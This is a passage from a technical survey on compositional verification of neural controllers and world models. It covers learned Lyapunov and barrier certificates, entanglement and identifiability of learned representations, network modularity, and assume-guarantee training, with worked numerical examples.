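
| System | State variables | In parts | Whole system, neural Lyapunov | Whole system, reinforcement learning with Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 linked microgrids | 10 | 2,027 | 1,887 | 2,235 |
| Voltage control at 8 points | 8 | 2,484 | 1,078 | 1,086 |
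| 5 trucks in a line | 15 | 2,055 | 1,979 | 707 |
| 4 drones in formation | 24 | 1,714 | 872 | 41 |

Training in parts did best in three of the four systems. The voltage result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reinforcement learning controller drove the simulator into states the simulator could not solve, and the team then assigned a fixed penalty.

Training in parts is most useful for larger systems. Trucks in the middle of the line have the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours, so they can share one controller and one Lyapunov function. Zhang and colleagues trained on 5 trucks and 4 drones and used the results unchanged for 100 of each. They estimated that training the 100-drone system as a whole would take about 250 hours. A standard linear controller, which needs no training, also scaled well, with a reward 6% lower for the trucks and 1% lower for the drones.

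The team acknowledged that the method needs known equations of motion and that reusing a certificate requires a strong symmetry between the small network and the large one. The method also learns from finite samples without verifying the result, so it produces "only candidate ISS Lyapunov functions", where ISS stands for input-to-state stability. These functions do not prove stability until they are verified. Later work has mostly tried to add this verification and remove the need for known equations.

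### What researchers have verified since

In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) verified neural Lyapunov functions for ten coupled oscillators with 20 state variables in total, too many for the solver to check as one system. They trained each function as if its oscillator were alone, then used the solver to bound each neighbour's influence separately and added up the bounds.

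The result shows how local certificates can fail to combine. In the more densely connected of two arrangements, each of the ten Lyapunov functions with two layers of 20 units passed its individual check, but the solver could not verify any stable region for the oscillators together. With two layers of 30 units or three layers of 10, it verified one. Because the oscillators were the same, the failure came from the first set of functions and the bounds they gave. The successful verifications took between 5 and 13 hours each. The method also still needs the equations of motion.

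Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations with a neural network trained on data. Their main example is a line of cars, in which the gain from each car to the next matters more than the stability of any one car. If every car amplifies a change of speed by 5%, the change is nearly 11 times as large when it reaches the fiftieth car. The method trains the controllers and Lyapunov functions, checks them with a network verifier, and adds any counterexamples to the training data, repeating these steps until the verifier finds none.

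The verifier checks the learned dynamics, so the proof needs a margin for the difference between the learned and true dynamics. The method compares the two on a grid of points and uses Lipschitz bounds to limit the error between those points. For example, suppose the largest error on the grid is 0.01, the true and learned dynamics each have a Lipschitz bound of 2, and the diagonal of a grid cell is 0.01. The error anywhere is then at most 0.01 + ½ × (2 + 2) × 0.01 = 0.03. If V has a Lipschitz bound of 5, its inequality must hold with a margin of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15.

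Cars with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours share a certificate, so the verifier checks only one of each kind. The table gives total training and verification time, with a limit of four hours.

| System | Every component separately | One of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| 50 cars | over 4 hours | 1,108 s |
| 20 drones | over 4 hours | 1,210 s |
| 50 microgrid inverters | over 4 hours | 1,051 s |

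In simulations with large changes of speed, the original controller amplified the disturbance by a factor of up to 4.6 from one car to the next. Controllers trained with the 2023 method still amplified it by a factor of up to 1.12, and the new controllers kept the factor below 1.

*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) extended the approach to components that receive old information about their neighbours. Verification must then cover recent histories as well as present states. Checking all histories directly took more than five hours even for the smallest systems. By checking only histories that the system could reach, and reusing certificates as before, the researchers verified systems of 50 components in 6 to 33 minutes.

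The run times hardly changed when the longest delay rose from one step to five, although this triples the number of past and present state values in each check. A uniform grid with fixed spacing would grow exponentially with that number, so the grid was probably much coarser for the longer delay, or the reachable ranges were very narrow.

Both papers still require some knowledge of the dynamics, in the form of a Lipschitz bound on the true motion. The 2025 paper assumes this bound from physics, and the 2026 paper suggests deriving it from an analytic model. Samples alone cannot provide the bound, because the motion could change sharply between any two of them.

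### Barrier certificates learned from data

A barrier certificate proves safety instead of convergence. It is a function B that is low on every starting state and high on every unsafe state, with a level in between that no run can cross. The states below that level form an inductive invariant, like the region R around the centreline.

Several groups build certificates for parts of an unknown system from data and then combine them. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) combines Lyapunov functions this way, using a small-gain condition and no separate verification step. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) combines barrier certificates and allows noisy data. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes other compositional safety results that hold only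 with a stated confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, avoid Lipschitz bounds by relying on monotonicity. A component is monotone if larger states and inputs never lead to a smaller next state. Road traffic is often monotone, since more cars now usually means no fewer cars a minute later. Suppose a road holds 10 to 12 cars and 3 to 4 more arrive. If the road is monotone, one simulation with 12 cars and 4 arrivals gives an upper limit for every case in that range, however sharply the traffic changes within it.

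The method divides each component's states and inputs into cells and uses the corners of the cells to train a monotone neural network as the component's barrier function. The training loss is zero only if the local conditions hold for whole cells, so it can confirm a certificate, which the 2023 loss could not. Each local condition lets a neighbour raise the barrier by a limited amount. A matrix inequality, which serves as the small-gain condition, then uses the known connections between components to check that these increases are safe in combination. Only the components have to be monotone, not the whole system.

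The number of simulations still grows quickly with the size of a component. With ten cells per variable, a component with two state variables and two inputs needs 10,000 simulations, and one with four of each needs 100 million. The definition of an unsafe system is also narrow, because it requires every component to be in its own unsafe set at once. To rule out a jam on one road, an engineer would have to declare every state of the other roads unsafe, then repeat the proof for each road that matters.

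Monotonicity is plausible for traffic or a population of animals, but not for a perception network, because making a pixel brighter may move the estimate in either direction. The controllers for the trucks, drones and power grids in these studies also receive measured states instead of camera images. For TaxiNet, such a certificate could cover the controller and the aircraft's motion, but the network's gain would have to be obtained another way.

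## Entanglement, and splitting a world model that was trained whole

The trucks and drones with learned certificates were already separate components. Each truck has its own position and speed and responds only to its neighbours, so an engineer can write its contract before training anything. A world model trained as a single network has no such division, because ordinary training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the model splits into separate parts. To verify the model in parts, someone first has to find parts whose effects on one another are known.

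Entanglement, a dependence between components that their interface and contracts do not state, makes this hard. Two components are entangled if replacing one with another version that meets the same contract could make the other break its guarantee while its stated assumption still holds. A true triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ rules this out, because it covers every system that contains M and satisfies A. So if two components are entangled, someone has relied on a triple that was false even before the replacement.

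Suppose an encoder underestimates the distance to an obstacle by 1 metre, and the braking controller trained with it has learned to add the metre back. The encoder's contract allows errors of up to 1 metre. A new encoder with no error meets this contract, but the controller still adds a metre, so the car stops a metre too late. The controller passed its tests with the old encoder, but nobody had shown that it works with every encoder the contract allows.

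In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this hazard of machine learning as "changing anything changes everything". Retraining can spread a change further. Suppose a model averages the readings of an equally accurate camera and radar, with a weight of 0.5 each. If the variance of the camera's errors becomes four times as large, the best weight for the radar rises to 0.8, although the radar has not changed.

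### Channels that the interface leaves out

The most direct form of entanglement is an undeclared channel. Two networks may share early layers, write to the same memory, or exchange information through attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer draws on the others. Standard attention gives every position it can reach a weight above zero, so each output formally depends on every input unless the designers block some connections.

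An undeclared channel undermines the proof of the basic assume-guarantee rule. The proof requires that joining M₁ to M₂ can only remove behaviours from M₂. If M₁ can write to M₂'s memory, joining them can add behaviours, and M₂ may violate an assumption that it satisfied on its own. The model checker's result for M₂ was correct only on the condition that no other component could write to M₂'s memory.

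Shared layers are easier to handle while their weights stay fixed, because the engineer can treat them as a separate component that feeds both networks. Retraining is harder because adjusting the shared layers for one network also changes the other's inputs. A fault in the shared layers also reaches both networks at once, so their failures are correlated. Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and see the risk in models that use shared parameters to predict the future and choose actions. The boundary between prediction and action is also less explicit in these models.

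Declaring the channel makes the proof rule valid again, but the interface may then contain thousands of numbers. An assumption about that many unlabelled numbers is hard to write and check.

### Codes whose meaning depends on joint training

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 1 metre per step, and two teams each train an encoder and a dynamics model together. The first encoder outputs the distance, z = d, and its dynamics model computes z′ = z − 1. The second outputs z = −d, and its dynamics model computes z′ = z + 1. Both pairs predict perfectly.

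If we now exchange the dynamics models, then at 20 metres the first encoder outputs 20 and the second dynamics model turns this into 21, when the true distance is 19. After ten steps, the predicted distance is 30 metres and the true distance is 10. None of the four networks is faulty. The proof fails where the encoder's guarantee should discharge the dynamics model's assumption, because the two statements use the symbol z for different quantities.

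An exchange can also succeed by luck. If the distance instead shrank by a tenth at each step, both dynamics models would be z′ = 0.9z, and exchanging them would change nothing. But the codes would still have opposite signs, so a controller trained on one would respond incorrectly to the other.

The remedy is to relate the code to something outside the networks, for example with the contract |z − d| ≤ 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. The second encoder fails this contract until someone adds a conversion step that multiplies its output by −1. Zheng and colleagues argue that an interface between neural and symbolic components should specify the meaning of the information it carries, including its coordinate system, units and time span. For a code of several hundred numbers with no agreed meaning, the conversion step would probably have to be another learned network, which would introduce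 its own errors.

The same ambiguity affects learned actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) considers models that infer unlabelled actions from recorded behaviour. It first identifies the actions separately for each observation, up to a reordering of the labels, so "action 1" could mean left in one scene and right in the next. It then proves that, under a continuity condition, one reordering applies to all scenes, though someone still has to find out which label means which action.

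### Dense dependence, and how coordinates can create it

If every variable depends on every other and the interface lists these dependencies, the proof rules remain valid but don't reduce the work. Each variable's parent set is the whole state, so its table has as many rows as an unfactored one, and an assumption about its surroundings has to describe all the other variables. The dependence becomes entanglement in the strict sense only if an engineer declares smaller parent sets that omit some of these dependencies.

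Dense dependence can be an artefact of the coordinates. Take two independent variables that fade at different rates:

x₁′ = 0.9x₁ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂.

Suppose the encoder outputs the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, so that y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The dynamics become

y₁′ = 0.7y₁ + 0.2y₂

y₂′ = 0.2y₁ + 0.7y₂.

The matrix now has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), so each variable has both variables as parents, although the system still consists of two parts that never interact.

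The rotation cannot be detected from prediction error, because rotating points preserves the distances between them. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for linear systems with Gaussian noise. If the true state is z and its dynamics matrix is A, then for any rotation Q, an encoder that outputs Qz and a dynamics model with matrix QAQᵀ reach the same minimum loss as the unrotated pair.

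In this example, an engineer can undo the rotation by calculating the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning. Each step multiplies the sum y₁ + y₂ by 0.9 and the difference y₂ − y₁ by 0.5, so the sum and difference are x₁ and x₂ apart from their scale. If both variables shrank at the same rate, the matrix would be diagonal in every rotated version, and the dynamics would not reveal the original axes. There is no equally general method for nonlinear dynamics.

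The safety property also affects which coordinates are suitable. The limit |x₁| ≤ 8 becomes |y₁ + y₂| ≤ 11.3 in the rotated coordinates, which is a joint condition on both variables. Coordinates that separate the dynamics may therefore still be unsuitable for a local guarantee if the property mixes them.

### Whether data can determine the coordinates

Variables are identifiable if the data determine them, perhaps up to some harmless change such as their order. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone are not enough. Suppose two or more independent variables z generate the images. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f such that

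- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- almost everywhere, every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

An image generator that starts from f(z) can produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method that receives only images cannot tell the two sets of variables apart, so if it separates one set, it mixes the other. For two Gaussian variables with equal variance, f can be the rotation above. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

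The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but allows methods with suitable built-in preferences. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data have structure, and that some models may naturally settle on the separated solution. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, and their results give little reason to rely on this. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true variables.

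They also found that increasing the training penalty generally made the numbers in an image's average code more correlated. Most of the methods penalise dependence between the numbers in a randomly sampled code, and those did become less correlated. But users normally take the average code, so that is what later components would receive. A low penalty in training therefore does not guarantee that the numbers in the encoder's output are independent.

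#### What sequences and actions add

A world model learns from sequences, which contain more information than separate images. Still images cannot distinguish x from y in the Gaussian example, but successive images show that x₁ fades more slowly than x₂.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) analyse LeJEPA, a training method with no decoder. It makes the codes of successive views as similar as it can while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. If the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and all lose correlation with their past values at the same rate, the best encoder outputs exactly a rotation or reflection of them. Nonlinear mixtures do worse because they are harder to predict. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, the quadratic part of any function of it has a correlation of only 0.81. Within the class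 of systems they consider, the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, but took some standard lemmas as axioms.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the rotated coordinates gives the same plans as planning in the true ones if the costs do not change under rotation, as with squared distance from the origin. A limit on cross-track error alone does change under rotation, so a rotation that does not affect these plans can still obstruct a local safety proof.

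Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to models that receive actions and prove that these models also recover the state up to a rotation, provided the least predictable true variable is more predictable than any nonlinear alternative. Without actions, the decays of 0.9 and 0.5 fail this condition, because the predictable share of x₂'s variance is 0.5² = 0.25, below the theorem's ceiling of 0.81² ≈ 0.66 for nonlinear alternatives. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since in their experiments the errors changed smoothly as the systems crossed the boundary.

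Their theorem also requires the recorded actions to vary in every direction even when the state is the same. Otherwise, a dynamics model can mix the behavior of the controller that collected the data into its account of the dynamics. Suppose the true motion is x′ = x + a, and every recorded action is a = −0.5x. The models x′ = x + a, x′ = 0.5x and x′ = −a all fit the recordings perfectly. But if a new controller uses a = −0.1x, then from x = 1 they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, and only the first is right.

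A little randomness in the recorded actions removes the ambiguity in principle, but Zhang and colleagues show that large errors can remain. In their setting, actions have a typical size of 1, with a random component of size σ. A model whose squared error on the recorded actions is δ above the minimum can have a squared error of δ/σ² on freely varied actions, which is 100δ when σ = 0.1.

#### Using sparsity to choose the axes

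A method can resolve the rotation ambiguity by preferring models with few dependencies. In the example, the original matrix has two nonzero entries and the rotated one has four. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on a sparsity theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues. Under this theorem, if the true dependencies are sparse and the learned model is consistent with them in a defined sense, the learned variables match the true ones except for their order and a separate invertible change to each. *IADD-TR* (2026), a method for model-based reinforcement learning, obtains a similar result for hidden variables by using actions as sufficiently varied interventions.

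That would be enough to split a model into its variables. To exchange parts between models, an engineer would also have to compare each variable with a physical measurement to fix its sign and units, because the theorems allow invertible changes such as turning d into −d.

These theorems concern ideal training, and their assumptions are hard to confirm for a particular network. The results of Zhang and colleagues apply to linear motion with Gaussian noise, and to observations that reveal the full state. A camera does not reveal the full state when another car blocks its view.

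### How modular trained networks turn out to be

Identifiability concerns the most that training could recover. Other research looks for modules in networks that have already been trained. Filan and colleagues (2020) grouped neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest, and Watanabe and colleagues grouped them by their connections or their activity. The groups exist, but Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) object in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that they may not correspond to separate functions. Weak connections between groups can also add up to a large influence. For example, a hundred connections with a weight of 0.01 each, all carrying activations of 10, together add 10 to a neuron's input.

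Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for modules by function. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight so that the network can still do one subtask. The weights the mask keeps are the module for that subtask. In one experiment, the networks took four numbers and computed two separate sums, each modulo 100. The table gives the accuracy on each sum for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, a network with an internal memory. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

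| Weights in use | Feedforward, sum 1 | Feedforward, sum 2 | LSTM, sum 1 | LSTM, sum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the module for sum 1 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that module | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Only the module for sum 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Everything except that module | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues regard this as a defect, because a network that reused one module would need less data. It partly helps verification, because the two sets of weights are almost separate components, but an engineer would have to verify addition twice.

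The separation seems to come from the separate inputs and outputs. When the networks added or multiplied the same two numbers and gave the answer at the same outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers. An LSTM masked for one operation tended to give invalid answers when given the other, which suggests that the two were intertwined.

Results are less encouraging on a language task in which networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on a subset of the commands that contained every rule needed for the rest. The masked networks did much worse on the remaining commands, so the networks had used weights specific to particular combinations of rules. A guarantee about how such a network handles "jump" alone might not carry over to "jump twice", because the network may use different weights for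 each.

All these tests measure accuracy on samples. They show which weights a subtask needs, but they do not bound how far one module can disturb another on an unusual input. The researchers also chose the subtasks in advance, but a world model trained on video may not come with a list of subtasks.

#### The same output from different structures

A network can predict well without being well organised internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained the same architecture from new random weights,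 in the usual way, to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

In the evolved network, the left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and single weights control features such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the final output, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning. The paper calls the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another.

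A simple rotation, like the one in the example, is unlikely to explain the trained network's disorder. Kumar and colleagues found that the disorder remained when they looked at the network's activity along its principal components and when they changed its weights in random directions. These tests cannot exclude every nonlinear change of coordinates, so the network may still be just as orderly in some other coordinates.

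The networks are tiny and the paper is a self-described position paper, so it is weak evidence about large world models. It does show that testing outputs cannot establish how a network is divided inside. The paper also mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add 3, 2 and 4 items of stationery but not 3, 2 and 4 birds, so the kind of object was an undeclared input to the sum. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models, but argue that the underlying structure may be unchanged.

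Fracture matters less for a network whose weights never change, because a proof about its inputs and outputs stays valid however the network is organized internally. It matters more when engineers retrain a network or reuse part of it. In the skull network, no small set of weights represents the mouth, so engineers could not replace the mouth and still rely on the evidence about the eyes.

### Recovering the parent sets

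Once engineers have found suitable variables, they can split a trained dynamics model f only if they know each output's parent set, the inputs it depends on. *CausalWAM* (2026) defines dependence through the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that measure how strongly each output responds to each input. An input is a parent of an output if the corresponding derivative is nonzero somewhere, so an input may still be a parent even if that derivative is zero at every sampled point.

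For example, suppose a world model predicts a car's next speed as

v′ = v − 0.5 × max(0, 10 − d),

where d is the gap to the car in front in metres. The car brakes only when the gap is below 10. If every sampled gap is between 15 and 80 metres, the derivative with respect to d is exactly zero at every sample. An engineer who drops d from the parent set gets a component that fits all the data and predicts no braking at a gap of 4 metres, where the original model predicts a slowdown of 3 metres per second in one step.

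A mask trained on the same data would cut the same connection. But if the engineers then deploy the masked model instead of the original, its parent sets are correct by construction and need no proof. The parts combine correctly, but the mistake is now in the model's predictions, which leave out the braking. Only a comparison with real cars would show it.

The engineers can use interventions to test states that are missing from the data. They set d to 4 metres, keep everything else the same, and watch which outputs change. This is harder in an entangled code, because changing y₁ alone in the rotation example changes both x₁ and x₂. Intervening on the model also tests only what the model computes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can agree on every observation and still disagree under intervention. The model's parent sets are needed for a proof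 about the model, but to guarantee anything about the road, engineers need the parent sets of real traffic, so they must also intervene on real cars or know the physics.

#### From an estimate to a proof

A finite number of samples, masks or interventions cannot prove that one variable never affects another. To prove that, the engineers need a bound that holds at every point of a region. A network verifier can try to find one by bounding the difference between the outputs of two copies of the model whose inputs differ only in d. In the braking example, it could prove that the difference is zero whenever the gap in both copies is at least 10 metres. The engineers could then drop d under a contract that assumes this gap, which another component would have to guarantee.

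More often the dependence will be small but not zero. Suppose the verifier proves that the derivative of f₁ with respect to x₂ never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, and that x₂ stays between −5 and 5. Replacing x₂ with zero then changes the prediction by at most 0.05. The engineers can remove x₂ from the parent set and add 0.05 to the disturbance that the contract for x₁ must tolerate. If nine tenths of any deviation in x₁ carries over to the next step, the added disturbance raises the bound on x₁ by at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

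But small dependences add up. If the model has 200 such variables and the engineers drop them all, the disturbance could reach 10 per step, which would add 100 to the bound. Dropping many weak connections may therefore be worse than keeping a few wide interfaces. The verifier's bounds may also be much larger than the true influence, for the same reasons that made gains too large in feedback loops. Failing to prove independence therefore does not show that the variables depend on each other.

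#### Splitting by information flow

Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, test statistical dependence instead of derivatives. They describe a world model as a transducer, a machine with a hidden memory that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. One of their examples is a solar-powered Mars rover. A single transducer could store the rover's position, the weather and the state of its battery in one memory. Three smaller transducers, for navigation, weather and power, can produce the same behaviour. The power transducer receives the motor commands and the measured sunlight and outputs the battery voltage.

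To find such a split, they define intransducibility, which measures how much information the past gives about future outputs and memory once the present memory and future inputs are known. It is zero exactly when the chosen memory and outputs form a transducer driven by the chosen inputs.

1. Find the smallest group of outputs and memory variables that the remaining outputs could drive with zero intransducibility.
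2. Check that the remaining memory variables can generate the remaining outputs without that group.
3. Split off the group as a component, and repeat with what is left until nothing more can be split.

Boyd and colleagues compare this to factoring a whole number into primes, with intransducibility as the remainder. Unlike prime factors, the components are not always unique, because several groups may be equally small.

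The method needs an exact model of the joint distribution or enough data to estimate information flow over time. An estimate from data will rarely be exactly zero, so engineers have to choose a threshold and again bound the remaining dependence. The algorithm also assigns whole variables to components, so it would keep y₁ and y₂ together even though they are a rotation of two independent variables. It covers only networks without feedback, in which past outputs never influence future inputs. It could separate the rover's weather from its navigation, but it does not yet cover a controller that responds to the camera.

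### Splitting in practice

No one seems to have published a case of training a world model whole, then splitting it and verifying the parts, although the literature is growing so fast that such a case could easily go unnoticed. The closest work either separates the parts during training or proposes verification as a goal.

*BRICKS-WM* (2026) argues that most latent world models mix the agent and its environment in one state. It builds the model from an agent module and a background module that communicate through a learned interface. Engineers can freeze the background and attach a new agent, and the paper reports performance comparable to leading models trained as one piece. This allows reuse but provides no proof about the combined model. The interface is a code whose meaning comes from training, so a new agent has to learn to match it.

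*DWM* (2026) divides each predicted change into a part caused by the world and a part caused by the action. An auxiliary branch predicts the world's part, and the method defines the action's part as the remainder. The two parts always add up to the full prediction, but they are not independent, because any error in the first appears in the second with the opposite sign. The method discards the auxiliary branch after training, so the deployed model is a single predictor with no separate parts to verify.

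In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that training first and verifying afterwards fails when the agent has to keep adapting. He proposes compositional world models that a verifier checks while they learn, with a measured bound on how far each differs from the real environment. In his example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the data contain no forklift traffic there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda that cites results for some parts of the proposal but does not demonstrate the whole.

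## Training components to keep their contracts

Engineers can choose the components and their interfaces first and then train each component to keep a contract, instead of searching a finished network for parts. This requires them to know a good division in advance, and a component may still violate its contract after training.

### Training against the worst neighbour

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate controller for each component of a network, such as each traffic light in a town. A component's next state depends on its own state and action and on the states of its neighbours. During training, an opponent chooses the neighbours' states. It can choose anything their contracts allow, and it tries to make the component fail. Each step of this game has three moves:

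1. The opponent picks a label for the neighbour, which is a coarse description such as "between 10 and 20 cars waiting".
2. The controller sees the label and picks an action.
3. The opponent picks an exact state that fits the label, and the component moves at random to its next state.

The controller learns to maximise its probability of success against this opponent. Call that probability v₁ for the first component and v₂ for the second. Kazemi and colleagues prove that

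P(both succeed) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

The two components influence each other, so the product bound needs a proof, which works backwards from the last step. If the components are in states s₁ and s₂, they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each of which depends on both states. The two random draws are independent once the states and actions are fixed, so both components succeed with probability p₁p₂. For a single step, v₁ and v₂ are the lowest values of p₁ and p₂ over the neighbour's possible states, so p₁p₂ is at least v₁v₂. One step earlier, the draws are again independent given the present states, so the same argument extends the bound back one step at a time to the start. The bound still holds if a neighbour breaks its contract, because that run counts as a failure in the neighbour's own factor.

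If each of nine intersections succeeds with probability 0.99 against the worst-case behaviour of its neighbours, the probability that all nine succeed is at least 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. This bound requires independent random draws, so the state must include common causes such as rain.

When controllers see only part of one another's state, finding the best ones is NP-hard for a fixed number of steps and undecidable when the number is unlimited. Kazemi and colleagues therefore maximise the lower bound instead of the true probability.

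#### Grid, rooms and traffic lights

They tested the method on three simulated systems.

- Two agents on a grid of four rows and three columns start at the middle of the top and bottom rows and have to swap places without colliding. After 10 minutes of training on a laptop, each agent kept to its own left and the swap always succeeded.
- Sixteen rooms form a ring, and each exchanges heat with the two beside it. Every room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at least once. Training took 10 minutes.
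- Nine intersections form a three-by-three grid. For 100 steps, no more than 20 cars may wait at any light. Each controller learns only whether a neighbour has fewer than 10 cars waiting, 10 to 20, or more than 20. Training took 100 minutes.

The components within each system are alike, so the team could train one controller and copy it. The paper plots how often the learned controllers for the rooms and the traffic lights succeeded in 1,000 simulations at each stage of training. These success rates are measurements of the whole system, not values of the proved bound.

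For the rooms, the guaranteed probability could be much lower than the simulated one. By the paper's heat-flow equation, a fully heated room between two rooms at 17 degrees settles at about 19. A neighbour keeps its contract if it reaches 21 degrees even once, but doing so lifts the room only to just under 21. If the two neighbours reach 21 at different times, the room may never reach its own target. The guaranteed probability is therefore zero unless the room starts at its target or the model of the neighbours excludes such behaviour. The rooms can still do well in simulation, because neighbours that follow the same policy are warm at about the same time.

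The learned values are also estimates. Minimax-Q, the learning algorithm, converges to the correct values in the limit if it stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. That result does not cover the neural network version used for the rooms and the traffic lights. To get a guarantee for a learned controller, an engineer would have to freeze it and then verify its worst case separately. The method also needs a specification for every component, and a simulator that can combine any state of a component with any state of its neighbours.

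### One controller per stretch of track

Components can also take turns instead of running side by side. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, use this arrangement for a simulated F1/10 car, a small racing car that senses the track walls with a laser scanner. Their tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree turns to the left and right, and 120-degree turns to the left and right. Each kind has a pre-region, where the car may enter, and a post-region, where it has to come out. The proof needs two facts:

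- From anywhere in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region in limited time without touching a wall.
- Every post-region lies inside the pre-region of whatever segment comes next.

By induction over segments, the car then completes any track built from the five kinds of segment, in any order and of any length. The guarantee can safely include "the car eventually finishes" because every segment has its own deadline.

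During training, the team rewarded the car for staying off the walls and for ending up where the next controller could take over, usually in the middle of the track. They trained one controller for each of the two right turns, each with two layers of 64 neurons. They mirrored the scan for left turns and reused the 90-degree controller on straights. From a distance, the scan does not always distinguish a corner from a straight, so additional networks predict which kind of segment the car is in. These predictions are sometimes wrong, so the proof covers the whole system, including the moments when the wrong controller is driving.

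For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single controllers, with up to 256 neurons per layer, to drive one complete track. None finished a lap safely. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked, but in this case dividing the task made it easier to learn as well as to verify.

Verification was still slow. The controller acts ten times a second, so a car moving at 2.4 metres per second can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller responds. To allow for this, the team had to verify a longer pre-region, which they cut into 1,000 pieces instead of 20. The table gives the average hours per piece.

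| Turn | Delay ignored (20 pieces) | Delay included (1,000 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 2.18 | 5.80 |
| 90 degrees left | 2.38 | 7.08 |
| 120 degrees right | 2.97 | 12.22 |
| 120 degrees left | 2.87 | 11.41 |

With the delay included, the four turns take about 36,500 hours of computing. If each piece ran on one core, that is 19 days on the team's 80-core machine. The neural networks accounted for about 5% of the time. Branching took more, because a laser ray that might hit either of two walls creates two cases to follow.

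The contract is also narrow. The track is 1.5 metres wide, but the computed pre-region is 8 centimetres wide, allows a heading error of about a quarter of a degree, and fixes the speed at 2.4 metres per second. The verified regions were only slightly larger. A bump that turned a real car by a degree or two as it entered a segment would probably take it outside the guarantee. The proof also relies on exact equations for the car, the scanner and the shape of each segment.

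### Sub-tasks that may fail

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) allows each controller to fail with some probability. A sub-task's contract consists of a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a minimum probability p of reaching an exit state within that limit from any entry state. Each exit set must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set, so that the same next sub-tasks are available from every state in an exit set.

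The contracts define a small Markov decision process whose states are the handover points and whose actions are the controllers. An action leads to the next handover point with probability p and otherwise to permanent failure. Neary and colleagues prove that if every controller meets its contract, the real system's probability of success is at least as high as the model's. The probabilities along a route can be multiplied because each p holds from every entry state, whatever happened earlier.

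The main example is a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava, that an agent must cross with probability at least 0.95. An optimiser works out the smallest probability of success, p, that each controller needs. For a route through three rooms, this is 0.983 per controller, since 0.983³ is about 0.95. A controller earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit in time and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of success.

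A controller may still fall short after using up its training budget. The optimiser then lowers that controller's contract to what it achieves and recalculates the others. If one of the three controllers stops improving at 0.97, the other two need 0.990 each. If it stops at 0.94, the route cannot reach 0.95 even if the others never fail, so the planner has to find a way around that room or report that the task is infeasible. The conference version, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), reports that the method avoided the parts of the labyrinth that were too hard to learn within the budget.

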